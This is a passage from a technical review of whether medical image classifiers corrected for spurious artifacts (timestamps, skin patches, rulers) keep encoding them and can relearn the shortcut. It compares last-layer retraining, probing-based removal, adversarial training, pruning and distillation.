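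None of these studies documents a corrected model whose shortcut returned in clinical use. To show that this had happened, a hospital would need to measure the model's use of the artifact at installation and again after the suspected return. Without the first measurement, it couldn't distinguish a returned shortcut from one that the correction had never fully removed. It would also need a record of any updates to the weights, since a frozen model and a retrained one fail for different reasons. Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require external validation of clinical AI models, and they recommend continuous monitoring of each group's error rates. Such monitoring could detect a new gap between groups, but the hospital would still have to test whether the artifact caused it.

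## The case for judging a correction by use alone

On one view of corrections, a developer needs to measure only whether the model still uses the artifact. The argument runs as follows:

1. A classifier can harm a patient only through its outputs.
2. If no output depends on an encoded artifact, the encoding changes no output.
3. Most networks encode many features that have no bearing on their task, so finding one more is not a sign of a fault.
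4. Decodability alone is therefore no defect in a corrected model.

The premise about unused encodings is true by definition. A critic can still object that harm sometimes arises other than through outputs, that nobody can show in practice that no output depends on the artifact, or that a former shortcut differs from the other irrelevant features in a network.

### Whether harm comes only through outputs

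The premise about harm fits a finished classifier that a hospital runs as delivered. It fits less well when a developer publishes the encoder and others train new heads on it, for tasks and data the developer never sees, because a test of the original head gives no information about the new ones. In Orgad and colleagues' occupation experiments, a new head trained on biased biographies brought back most of the gender pattern that subsampling had removed. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, argue that probes can't identify what a model relies on, but they make an exception for representations that others reuse, where a probe can show what information is available to those users, however it got there.

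A defender can reply that a timestamp in a published representation harms nobody until some head uses it. Whoever trains that head has the new data and can test the result by adding timestamps to images. They would still need this test if the artifact were deleted from the encoder, because new data can teach the shortcut again. In Steed and colleagues' experiments, a network with random initial weights learned almost the same gender bias from the biographies as a pretrained one.

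This reply assumes that the user knows about the timestamp. The developer who corrected the shortcut knows, but a user with a few hundred biopsy images may not. Judging a correction by use therefore works for published encoders only if developers also tell users what they know about artifacts, and preferably provide test images.

Encoding some attributes can do harm even if the model doesn't use them. If a hospital sends representations to a contractor who can decode patients' race from them, it has disclosed private information, even if no diagnosis depends on race. In that case the representation is itself an output. Encoding a camera's timestamp raises no such concern in most settings.

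### Robustness with the encoder left alone

If an artifact can remain in an encoder without affecting predictions, it should be possible to make a biased network robust by changing only its head. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* provides the main evidence that this works. Kirichenko and colleagues first examined whether networks that rely on backgrounds still learn to recognise birds. They trained ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds that varied in how often the background matched the bird, then tested them on ordinary images and on birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

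| Training images | Ordinary test images | Grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

A network that had never seen a water bird on land misclassified most of its worst group, yet it did almost as well on grey backgrounds as a network trained without the correlation. It had learned to recognise the birds, but the background outweighed them. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that each class score was close to a simple sum:

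score(image) ≈ score(bird alone) + score

If the two contributions add up in this way, a new head can reduce the background's contribution and keep the bird's. The networks started from ImageNet weights, which probably helped them recognise birds, but the researchers found similar results on other datasets without pretraining.

They then replaced each head with a new one, which they fitted on ten random balanced subsets of the validation data, averaging the resulting weights. The fitting used a penalty on the weights' absolute size that sets many of them to zero. The next table compares the new heads' worst-group accuracy, in per cent, with that of group DRO, which trains every layer.

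| Dataset and artifact | Original head | New head | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA, gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI, negation words | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments, mentions of identity groups | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

Group DRO needs a group label for every training image or text, whereas the new heads needed labels only for the validation data. Average accuracy fell by 0.7 to 4.9 points because the shortcut gives the right answer in most cases.

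These results show that robustness can improve greatly without any change to the encoder, but a new head isn't always enough. Kirichenko and colleagues built images with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit matched the vehicle in every training image, the encoder learned too little about vehicles for a new head to classify them well.

Their experiment on texture also shows the limits of the method. They measured how often a network classifies by shape when test images show one object with the texture of another. An ordinary ResNet-50 did so in 21.4% of cases. Training a new head on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%, so the new head achieved only about a fifth of the full network's gain.

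### The dispute over last-layer retraining

Two of the researchers' benchmarks contain photographs, but neither is medical. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried the method on about 20,000 skin-lesion photographs from the ISIC archive in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* The artifact was a coloured patch stuck to the skin, which appeared in nearly half of the benign cases and in no malignant ones. They created the missing group, malignant cases with patches, by copying patches onto 60 malignant validation images and 479 malignant test images. The table gives each group's accuracy in per cent.

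| Group | Original head | New head |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, real patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group that was worst before the correction. After the correction, the worst group was benign lesions without a patch, at 77.7%. Worst-group accuracy as usually defined therefore rose by 13 points rather than 21, and average accuracy fell from 90.1% to 87.4%.

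To see what the new head relied on, Le and colleagues made heat maps showing which parts of an image activated individual neurons in the encoder's last layer. The new head gave zero weight to 96% of these neurons, including ones that responded mainly to patches. But it kept some neurons that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. They conclude that the corrected model remains susceptible to the shortcut, but caution that the heat maps may be inaccurate and that the result may not apply to other datasets.

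The new head may also have learned a new shortcut, treating signs of pasting as evidence of cancer. In its training data, the patches on malignant images were all pasted, while those on benign images were real. It detected 98.6% of malignant lesions with a pasted patch and 85.8% without one. The original model detected 65.0% with a pasted patch and 64.4% without, so the pasted patches hardly affected it. If it had treated any patch as a sign of a benign lesion, it should have missed more malignant lesions with a patch than without one. Pasting patches onto benign lesions as well, and comparing the outputs for each image with and without a patch, would test whether the new head relies on signs of pasting.

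A defender of the use standard can fully accept Le and colleagues' conclusion. If a neuron with a nonzero weight switches from the lesion to the patch, the patch can change the output, and the correction has failed by the use standard too. Their study instead casts doubt on worst-group accuracy as a measure of use. So do Lu and Ji's amplification tests, in which some retrained heads lost much of their worst-group accuracy.

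Neurons that respond to two things also complicate the case for deletion. Suppose one neuron outputs m = lesion + patch and another outputs p = patch. A head that computes m − p ignores the patch, because the readable artifact in p cancels the one in m. If a correction deletes p, or a penalty sets its weight to zero, the head has only m, and the patch affects its score again. Subtraction wouldn't help with the neurons that Le and colleagues describe, because it can't restore their lost response to the lesion.

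Later work helps explain when a new head is enough. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why retraining the last layer had sometimes seemed to help even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. They first suspected that the method benefits because a network represents familiar and new examples differently, but their experiments did not support this.

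They then varied the balance of both datasets, making the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the majority groups. Retraining the head clearly improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. When the held-out data were less balanced, accuracy fell. The benefit therefore comes from better-balanced data, and retraining a head does not by itself remove a shortcut. Hill and colleagues still consider the method effective when group labels exist only for held-out data.

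Balanced data can be hard to obtain. Delzer and Bender compared corrections on datasets of 1,000 images in which the artifact matched the label 98% of the time. The smallest groups had eight training images each, so a balanced set of four groups contains only 32 images, which may not represent the groups well. Methods that use explanations of the model's decisions generally did better than last-layer retraining and group DRO. The most consistent was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which adds edited images to the training data to break the correlation between artifact and label.

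The problem can also lie in the encoder. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that last-layer retraining works by reducing reliance on the part of the network that computes the spurious feature. But a network may not keep the valid and spurious features separate when data are limited or when the two are similarly complex. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) points out that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. The researchers trained a new classifier on selected features from all layers and significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

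*Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) instead changes how a frozen network combines features from different parts of an image. This method outperformed last-layer retraining on every architecture tested, although the two did about equally well when the artifact completely overlapped the object. Training the encoder to learn better features improved both methods. These remedies give the head more or better information from the encoder, and none requires erasing the artifact.

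### How much networks encode without needing it

Ravichander and colleagues tested the premise about irrelevant features by making a property useless for a task and checking whether a network encoded it anyway. They trained one set of natural language inference models only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help predict the label, and another set on the same number of ordinary pairs. In one type of network, a probe identified tense with 82.8% accuracy after past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training, compared with 50% for guessing. The results were similar for whether subjects and objects were singular or plural.

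Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. When the researchers started from random vectors instead, the tense probe's accuracy fell to about 61%. The experiment is also incomplete evidence about whether the network used tense. Training on a single tense gives a network no reason to either use tense or ignore it, and the researchers didn't test whether changing the tense changed the predictions.

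Their artificial task is better in this respect. The network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter c into a random half of the strings. Because c was inserted at random, the best strategy was to ignore it, yet a probe still detected its presence well above chance. Networks with smaller representations encoded it less well, so spare capacity may partly explain why networks encode irrelevant information.

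Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested use more directly in *Amnesic Probing*. They removed properties from the last layer of the language model BERT and measured how well it still predicted words. To remove a property, they trained a linear probe to predict it, projected out the directions the probe used, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common class. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

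A probe identified whether a word began a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer. Removing this information changed word-prediction accuracy from 94.00% to 94.21%, so the model's final step apparently didn't depend on it. Removing information about broad parts of speech, which a probe identified with 92.3% accuracy, reduced word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with importance for word prediction, though six properties are too few to rule out a correlation.

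The original removal method removed too much besides the information it targeted. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the tests. When the original method removed information about grammatical relations between words, word-prediction accuracy fell to 8.7%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 4.7%, so the drop was little evidence about the model's use of grammar. With LEACE, accuracy fell only to 86.8%, compared with 93.7% for random directions.

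The original study therefore overstated how much the model depends on some properties. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not repeat the test on phrase boundaries, but the method's tendency to remove too much matters less there, because word prediction still didn't suffer.

A critic can object that tense and phrase boundaries were never shortcuts, whereas a timestamp once predicted the label and the network had learned to use it for the diagnosis. In Min and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor returned in repaired networks after training on a few images containing the trigger, while the same training left a clean network almost unaffected. A feature's history can therefore matter even when its current effect is close to zero.

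Those who would judge a correction by use alone answer that a probe doesn't reveal whether a network once used a feature as a shortcut. Glocker and colleagues could decode race as easily from a network that had never processed an X-ray as from one trained to diagnose lung disease. This supports the claim that decodability alone is no defect, but it doesn't show that a former shortcut is as harmless as a feature the network never used.

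### When group membership is the feature

Unlike timestamps, sex, age and race can be related to disease. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) asked in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* whether medical models should be unable to encode these attributes. They concluded that encoding group membership does not in itself violate fairness.

For example, breast cancer is more common in women, so an accurate classifier's predictions, and the representation behind them, must carry some information about sex. As more diseases that differ in frequency between groups are included, the correct diagnoses alone can identify a patient's group more accurately. Zhao and Gordon's bound implies that a model prevented from encoding group membership would then have to make errors.

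One could instead ask for representations that have the same distribution in both groups among patients with the same diagnosis. Petersen and colleagues object that a diagnosis can cover very different conditions. Suppose sick patients usually have severe disease in one group and mild disease in the other. To make the distributions match, the encoder has to represent some severe cases in the first group the same way as milder cases in the second, so the model assigns them the same risk.

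Representations that are uniform across groups may require a model to treat similar patients differently, so they don't guarantee fair treatment. They also aren't necessary for equal error rates, which developers can pursue directly. And a representation that hides group membership at one hospital may not hide it at another where patients or scanners differ.

Petersen and colleagues suggest that encoding can sometimes help. A model that learns only the aspects of sex or ethnicity relevant to a disease could represent them as matters of degree. It might then work better for people who don't fit the usual categories, such as nonbinary or mixed-race patients, than a model given a group label. They call this a highly idealised picture and don't test it. They also accept that a model that encodes group membership could discriminate, so they call for thorough comparisons of how well it performs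 across patient groups.

The argument transfers only partly to other artifacts. A timestamp contains no information about how severe a lesion is, so a perfect deletion would lose no medical information. For sex, the use standard itself is hard to apply. A researcher who wants to change only a patient's sex in an X-ray must decide whether to also change the shape of the torso, the size of the organs and the typical signs of disease. Different choices give different measures of use, and some of the changes involve valid evidence. To prevent demographic shortcuts, Petersen and colleagues point to methods such as Brown and colleagues' test, which varies how strongly a model encodes an attribute.

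### Features that the next task may need

Whether a feature is an artifact depends on the task. Some skin-lesion photographs contain a ruler. The ruler is not valid evidence of malignancy, but a model that estimates the lesion's diameter from photographs taken at different distances needs it to judge scale. A developer who removes ruler information from a shared encoder protects the diagnostic head but harms the measuring head. Kirichenko and colleagues got similar results on Waterbirds when they made the background the label and the bird the artifact.

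Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, make a general case for keeping such features. For a representation Φ and data distribution P, they consider the lowest expected loss that a linear head can achieve:

C(P, Φ) = min over w of E[loss(w·Φ(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P

A feature is redundant on P if adding it to Φ doesn't lower this loss, but it may still lower the loss on another distribution Q. Ordinary training doesn't reward keeping a feature that is redundant on the training data, and a developer can't know which features a later task will need. Zhang and Bottou therefore warn against selecting features too early.

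They use weight decay, which tends to eliminate redundant features, to illustrate the drawback. Weight decay raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 from 91.4% to 94.9%. But when they froze the encoder and trained a new linear head to recognise the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, accuracy was only 29.2% with weight decay, compared with 49.7% without. When they trained the encoder on CIFAR-100 and the new head on CIFAR-10, the difference was smaller, at 75.9% with weight decay and 78.9% without.

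They also joined the representations of separately trained networks that differed only in their random seeds. With ten ResNet-50s, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 78.4% on ImageNet and from 37.9% to 49.7% on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals. A single wide network with more parameters than the ten together reached only 38.7% on iNaturalist, so size doesn't explain the gain.

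The result was similar for detecting tumours in tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Starting from the joint representation of 20 networks, instead of the representation of one, raised accuracy from 66.6% to 76.5% and reduced the standard deviation between runs from 9.8 to 0.5 percentage points.

These experiments support keeping a broad range of features, but they don't separate valid features from artifacts. They don't imply that deleting a single timestamp direction would have reduced accuracy on the later tasks. A richer encoder can also pass on more shortcuts, as when Salman and colleagues' yellow squares carried over to new classifiers. The argument is strongest for general-purpose encoders and for features with other plausible uses, such as rulers or text. For an encoder that serves only one diagnostic task, the main remaining argument against deletion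 is that it can reduce accuracy on that task.

### What a use test covers

Judging a correction by use alone gives a verdict that covers only the head, weights and inputs tested. Hill and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy rose or fell with the balance of the data used to retrain the head, so a developer who replaces the head must test again, even if the encoder is the same.

The same is true after any update to the weights. The test is easy to run for a timestamp, because it needs only a set of images and a program that adds the stamp. But the backdoor experiments showed that passing the test doesn't indicate how easily a model would relearn the shortcut. A developer who expects to update a model therefore needs other evidence about relearning, though not necessarily from a probe.

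The choice of inputs can also change the result. Elazar and colleagues found no sign that BERT used phrase boundaries when the word it had to predict was visible. When they hid the word, as in BERT's original training, removing the information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 57.3%. The effect is small, but a test using only visible words would have missed it.

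Average accuracy can also hide a model's use of an artifact. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, trained a network to recognise squares, ovals and hearts. In about 60% of the training images, the shape's position matched its class, with squares on the left. This weak correlation did not reduce accuracy on test images without it, and the six images with the highest scores for "square" showed no preference for the left. But of six images with scores near zero, three showed other shapes on the left. So few images are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the algebra, which predicts that a small remaining weight changes decisions only in borderline cases. A test for timestamps should therefore compare the model's scores with and without the stamp, because a shift too small to change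 most diagnoses will still show in the scores.

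## Trials that delete the encoding or block its reuse

If residual encoding helps a shortcut return, weakening the encoding should make its return slower or less likely, as long as nothing else in the model changes. A clean trial would start with corrected models that all ignore the artifact, weaken the encoding in some of them, and use a probe to check that the encoding is weaker. It would then run the same relearning test on all of them. Existing trials seem to cover only parts of this design.

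### Training against an adversary

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether adversarial training removes an attribute from an encoder. They trained small recurrent networks on tweets to predict either sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user. At the same time, they trained an adversary to predict the tweet author's race, gender or age from the encoder's representation. A gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary passes the representation forward unchanged but multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ on the way back, so the encoder learns to make the attribute harder for the adversary to predict.

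During training, the adversary's accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the adversary's architecture on the same tweets. The table gives the new classifier's accuracy in per cent.

| Task and attribute | Encoder trained normally | Encoder trained against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
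| Mentions, race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mentions, age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

The gap probably arises because the adversary trains on an encoder that changes at every step, while the new classifier trains on a fixed one. Overfitting doesn't explain the gap, since the new classifier recovered race from the sentiment encoder with 59.7% accuracy on tweets left out of the adversarial training, higher than before. Training against five adversaries at once lowered recovery accuracy to about 55% in the three cases tested, but with ten adversaries the network couldn't learn its main task.

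The setting closest to a shortcut was a version of the data in which race was correlated with sentiment. There, the new classifier recovered race from a normally trained encoder with 73.5% accuracy. Training the encoder against five adversaries reduced this to 58.6%, but sentiment accuracy also fell, from 79.5% to 71.5%. Some of that loss is expected because race helped to predict sentiment in these data.

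Elazar and Goldberg measured only decodability. They didn't test whether the sentiment predictions used race, and they didn't train the encoders further on biased data. The adversarially trained X-ray models from Boston did relatively well at other hospitals, but they weren't retrained in that study either.

### How a probe can misdirect removal

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that leftover information does not mean adversarial removal has failed, since a classifier may not use that information. They object instead that removal methods that rely on a probe can make a classifier use an artifact it previously ignored.

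The problem arises even when the probe is always right. Suppose an encoder outputs a lesion score m and a timestamp coordinate t. Most photographs with a timestamp are at (1, 1) and most without one are at (−1, −1), but harmless lesions with a timestamp are at (−1, 3) and melanomas without one are at (1, −3). A probe that uses only t classifies every photograph correctly, as does one that uses m + t. The margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest photograph, is 1 for t and √2 for m + t. Training that maximises the margin therefore selects m + t over t, and logistic regression on separable data gradually approaches the same solution.

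Projecting out that direction changes the lesion coordinate from m to (m − t)/2. A typical melanoma with m = 1 now scores 1 without a timestamp (t = −1) and 0 with one (t = 1). Timestamps had no effect on the head before the projection, because it used only m, but now a timestamp lowers the score.

Kumar and colleagues proved that this happens whenever the valid features separate the photographs nearest to the ideal probe's boundary. They also showed that repeating the procedure shrinks the representation and can eventually destroy it. To test this, they applied iterative projection, the method used in the original amnesic probing experiments, to classifiers they had trained not to use the artifact. A sound method should have left these classifiers unchanged.

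In a synthetic task, the classifier had to detect number words, and the artifact was sentence length. Accuracy eventually fell to 50% however strongly the two were correlated. Stopping early didn't avoid the problem. When the artifact agreed with the label in 80% of examples, accuracy began to drop after about seven projections, and by then changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. On natural language inference, where the artifact was negation words, the method reduced classifiers to guessing whenever the correlation was above zero.

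LEACE, which came out a year later, needs only one projection and doesn't fit a probe, so it avoids the repeated damage. But results on the chest-tube radiographs showed that LEACE can still reverse a shortcut when the artifact and the diagnosis are correlated.

Adversarial training has a similar weakness. Kumar and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, one encoder can retain the artifact and another remove it while the adversary is equally accurate on both. The encoder that retains the artifact can have the larger margin on the main task, so training may prefer it. To measure use in their experiments, they compared a model's accuracy on the groups that break the correlation with that of a clean model:

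spuriousness = |1 − (model's accuracy / clean model's accuracy)|

A model that scores 60% where a clean one scores 80% has a spuriousness of 0.25. Adversarial training lowered spuriousness for natural language inference but left it well above zero. It made no significant difference on two collections of tweets, and on the synthetic task it made the model depend on sentence length, which ordinary training had not done.

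These experiments measured use immediately after removal, not whether it returned after later training. They also complicate any trial of re-emergence, because if a model relies on timestamps after their encoding has been "deleted" and the network fine-tuned, the deletion itself may have created the reliance.

### Pruning what approved images don't need

All these methods require labels for the artifact. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for a correction that works when the user doesn't know what the artifact is. They assume the user has downloaded a trained model and has some clean images on which its predictions and explanations both look right. Their method, explanation-guided exposure minimisation (EGEM), keeps what the model needs for those images and weakens its response to everything else.

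The explanations assign each connection in the network a score of roughly a·w·d, where a is the activation of the sending neuron, w is the connection's weight, and d reflects how the receiving neuron affects the output. EGEM tries to keep these scores unchanged while making the weights small. If a and d are independent, it minimises for each connection

E[a²](w − w_old)² + λw²

where the average is over the approved images. Setting the derivative to zero gives

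w = w_old · E[a²] / (E[a²] + λ)

With λ = 0.01, a neuron whose mean squared activation is 1 keeps 99% of its outgoing weight. A neuron that detects timestamps and is almost inactive on the approved images, with a mean squared activation of 0.0001, keeps 1%. One neuron often contributes to several features, so a variant called PCA-EGEM first rotates the activations to their principal components on the approved images and then prunes those components. The user chooses the strongest pruning that lowers accuracy on held-out clean images by at most about 5%.

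Linhardt and colleagues tested this on ISIC2019, where some images of harmless moles contain coloured patches. They refined the model with up to 700 patch-free images per class, then pasted a patch onto every test image. Only PCA-EGEM raised accuracy on these images by more than ten percentage points, and it maintained accuracy on clean images. No method completely removed the effect of the patches. Fine-tuning the whole network on the patch-free images improved accuracy on clean images but barely changed it on patched ones, so omitting the artifact from the new data was not enough to make the model ignore it.

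The largest gain was on film reviews. The researchers appended the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion" to a quarter of the positive training reviews. The accuracy of a classifier trained on this data fell from 92.4% to 50% when they added the sentence to every test review. After PCA-EGEM, accuracy was 88.8% with the sentence and 90.1% without it.

They also tried the sentence without the word "unrefined", which the model splits into pieces that include "fine". The classifier then didn't learn the shortcut. The pretrained model seems to encode "fine" strongly as a sign of sentiment. This is only one comparison, in a model nobody had corrected, but it suggests that existing encoding can determine whether a shortcut forms.

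The main experiments did not test whether later training brings the shortcuts back. The way a developer implements the pruning affects this risk. Multiplying a neuron's activation by c gives the same predictions as multiplying its outgoing weights by c, but the two versions respond differently to further training. If a fixed scaling layer shrinks the activation, the first training step on the next layer's weights restores the artifact's influence at c² times the normal speed, which is 10,000 times slower when c = 0.01. If the developer shrinks the weights instead, the activation keeps its full strength, and that step restores the influence at the normal speed.

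### Which layers a deletion would have to reach

Deleting an artifact from one layer may not help much if later layers can learn it again. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, studied which layers contribute to a shortcut. They divided each network into six blocks and trained hybrids in which the early blocks learned from clean data and the later blocks learned from biased data. In the clean data, the artifact was still present but didn't predict the label.

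The biased networks made more errors on clean test images than the clean networks. The table shows the percentage of this extra error that disappeared as each successive block switched to clean training. The artifacts were a small digit blended into one corner of CIFAR-10 images, the background in Waterbirds and gender in CelebA. All networks started from ImageNet weights.

| Network and artifact | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Last layer |
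|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, digit | 2.4 | 10.5 | 26.1 | 45.6 | 15.7 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-18, background | 6.7 | 11.7 | 18.9 | 27.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| ResNet-18, gender | 0.7 | −3.2 | 9.2 | 23.0 | 64.5 | 6.2 |
| Vision transformer, digit | 1.1 | 40.3 | 39.5 | 15.1 | 4.3 | 0.1 |

The digit is the artifact most like a timestamp. With the digit, clean training of the first four blocks of ResNet-18 prevented about 85% of the extra error, even though the fifth block and the last layer learned from biased data. With gender, clean training of the same blocks prevented only about 30%. Dataset and architecture together accounted for more than 80% of the variation in this pattern, so a developer who wants to protect a model against later fine-tuning can't rely on a fixed choice of layer.

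The last-layer results come close to a causal test for new heads. When the encoder was trained on clean data and only the last layer on biased data, almost none of the extra error appeared. In the ResNet-18 trained on Waterbirds, training only the last layer on biased data raised the error rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, compared with 16 points when the whole network was trained on biased data. Training the encoder on clean data can therefore protect a new head almost completely, even when the artifact matches the label in about 99% of the new data.

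But the clean encoders may still have encoded the artifact. Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest that such encoders make the last layer use the valid features. This agrees with the two-input theory, in which a head that already classifies well has little error left for the artifact to reduce. Without probe scores for the clean and biased encoders, the experiment can't distinguish the effect of weaker artifact encoding from the effect of better valid features.

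A head can also compensate for much of a biased encoder's effect. Training only the last layer on clean data removed between 67% and 88% of the extra error, depending on the network and the artifact.

### Copying the model into a fresh network

Distillation doesn't require choosing which layer to clean, because it copies only the model's outputs. Lee and colleagues first found that a new network trained to imitate a model that never learned Korean was also slow to learn Korean. In practice, a developer has no such model, only one that has unlearned the skill imperfectly. The researchers therefore used three standard unlearning methods to suppress Korean, or multiplication and division, and trained a randomly initialised network to imitate each resulting model.

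The copies relearned the skill much more slowly than the models they imitated, and in some cases about as slowly as a network trained on filtered data. Their resistance to relearning depended partly on how well the original model had unlearned the skill. One unlearning method left an arithmetic model with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on the forbidden operations, compared with 80% and 1.3% for another, and the copy of the first model was less resistant to relearning.

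Their less expensive version starts from a damaged copy of the suppressed model, with weights

W = (1 − α)W_suppressed + αβN

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old network to discard, and β scales the noise. For Korean, α = 0.2 already slowed relearning noticeably. For multiplication and division, α had to be at least 0.55. The amount of damage needed thus depends on the skill, and a developer can find it only by running a relearning test.

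Lee and colleagues also applied the method to hazardous knowledge in Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. With α = 0.25 and no noise, the model relearned the knowledge more slowly in every configuration, but its score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88%. Other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance and performance. The researchers suspect they distilled too briefly, with data equal to only 0.015% of the original training corpus.

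This does test re-emergence, but of skills rather than shortcuts. It also changes the whole network and doesn't measure encoding, so it can't show whether a weaker encoding causes the slower relearning.

When a corrected classifier is distilled, the new network could learn the shortcut from a teacher that doesn't use it, a risk that doesn't arise with Korean. Suppose a corrected skin classifier ignores timestamps and is right for 90% of lesions in every group. If timestamps match the diagnosis in 95% of the original images, they also match the classifier's predictions in 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% of them, and a new network trained on those predictions could learn to rely on the timestamps. To avoid this, the developer would have to paste timestamps at random onto the images used for distillation.

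### Keeping a direction out of further training

A developer who controls the later training could also block the artifact's direction during that training and unblock it afterwards. In the two-input classifier, suppose the head's timestamp weight starts at zero and a projection sets the timestamp coordinate to a constant during fine-tuning. If the photographs are centred so that this constant is zero, the timestamp weight receives no gradient, even when timestamps match the diagnosis 95% of the time. When the developer removes the projection, the weight is still zero, and the encoder still has the timestamp information for other uses.

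As with P-ClArC, this protection depends on an accurate direction and on frozen layers before the projection. It also does nothing if someone later trains the model without the projection.

Such a trial would isolate the effect of reusing an encoding better than distillation does, because the two groups of models could start with identical weights. If models trained with the projection stayed robust and those trained without it relapsed, access to that direction would have caused the relapse. Projecting a random direction of equal variance out of a third group would show whether blocking any direction has the same effect.

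### What deletion costs

Artifact directions rarely contain only the artifact. Bareeva and colleagues examined the "reflection" artifact, a bright spot of light on the skin, in ISIC2019. In a ResNet-18, clean images of pale skin or white skin patches also scored highly along the reflection direction, so a projection that removes reflections will also remove some information about the skin.

One trial compared P-ClArC, used to suppress the directions for reflections, band-aids and skin markers together, with a conditional version, R-ClArC. R-ClArC first runs the model normally, then applies the projection only if the image meets a condition. In the version shown here, a detector must find the artifact and the model must predict a class associated with it. The table gives accuracy on clean images in per cent.

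| Network | No correction | P-ClArC | R-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.0 |
| VGG-16 | 79.5 | 63.8 | 79.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 | 51.5 | 84.4 |

The conditional version avoids nearly all the damage to clean images, but it can miss images that need correcting. When the researchers added a reflection to every test image, the uncorrected VGG-16 scored 20.1%, P-ClArC 56.8% and this version of R-ClArC only 27.4%. Using the predicted class as the only condition raised R-ClArC's score to 47.7%.

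R-ClArC also keeps the artifact encoded instead of deleting it, because a detector has to find the artifact in the model's activations. Bareeva and colleagues didn't retrain the corrected models, but the method doesn't protect anyone who reuses the encoder without the correction.

Completely removing a spurious feature can lower a model's accuracy, even if the feature occurs equally often with every label. Khani and Liang (2020) showed this in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* for linear regression with more features than training examples, where many sets of weights fit the data and training favours small weights. They also showed that the removal can make the model more sensitive to other spurious features.

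Blocking a model's access to an artifact can lower its accuracy, as a small example shows. Suppose a lesion's risk score is twice the sum of two signs, an irregular border and uneven colour, and doctors place one ruler in the photograph for each sign. The only training photograph has an irregular border, normal colour and one ruler, so its score is 2. The smallest weights that fit are 1 for the border, 0 for colour and 1 for the ruler. For a new lesion with only uneven colour and one ruler, the model predicts 1 instead of the correct 2. A model without access to the ruler would put a weight of 2 on the border and predict 0. The ruler gave the first model some information about uneven colour, which it had not seen in training. This advantage would disappear at a clinic that never uses rulers, where both models would predict 0 for the same lesion.

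Khani and Liang found that removing spurious features reduced accuracy in nonlinear models too, on CelebA and on toxic comments. They report that robust self-training can remove these features without reducing overall accuracy. The loss therefore depends on how training compensates for the missing features as well as on which features it removes.

For attributes that may carry medical information, another option is to remove them from the image representation and supply them separately afterward. Gao, Hao and Zhou (2024) did this in *FairREAD* with age, sex and race on CheXpert. Averaged over four conditions, AUROC was 0.819 with ordinary training, 0.788 and 0.791 with two existing removal methods, and 0.839 with their method. The largest between-group difference in error rates fell from 0.168 to 0.129.

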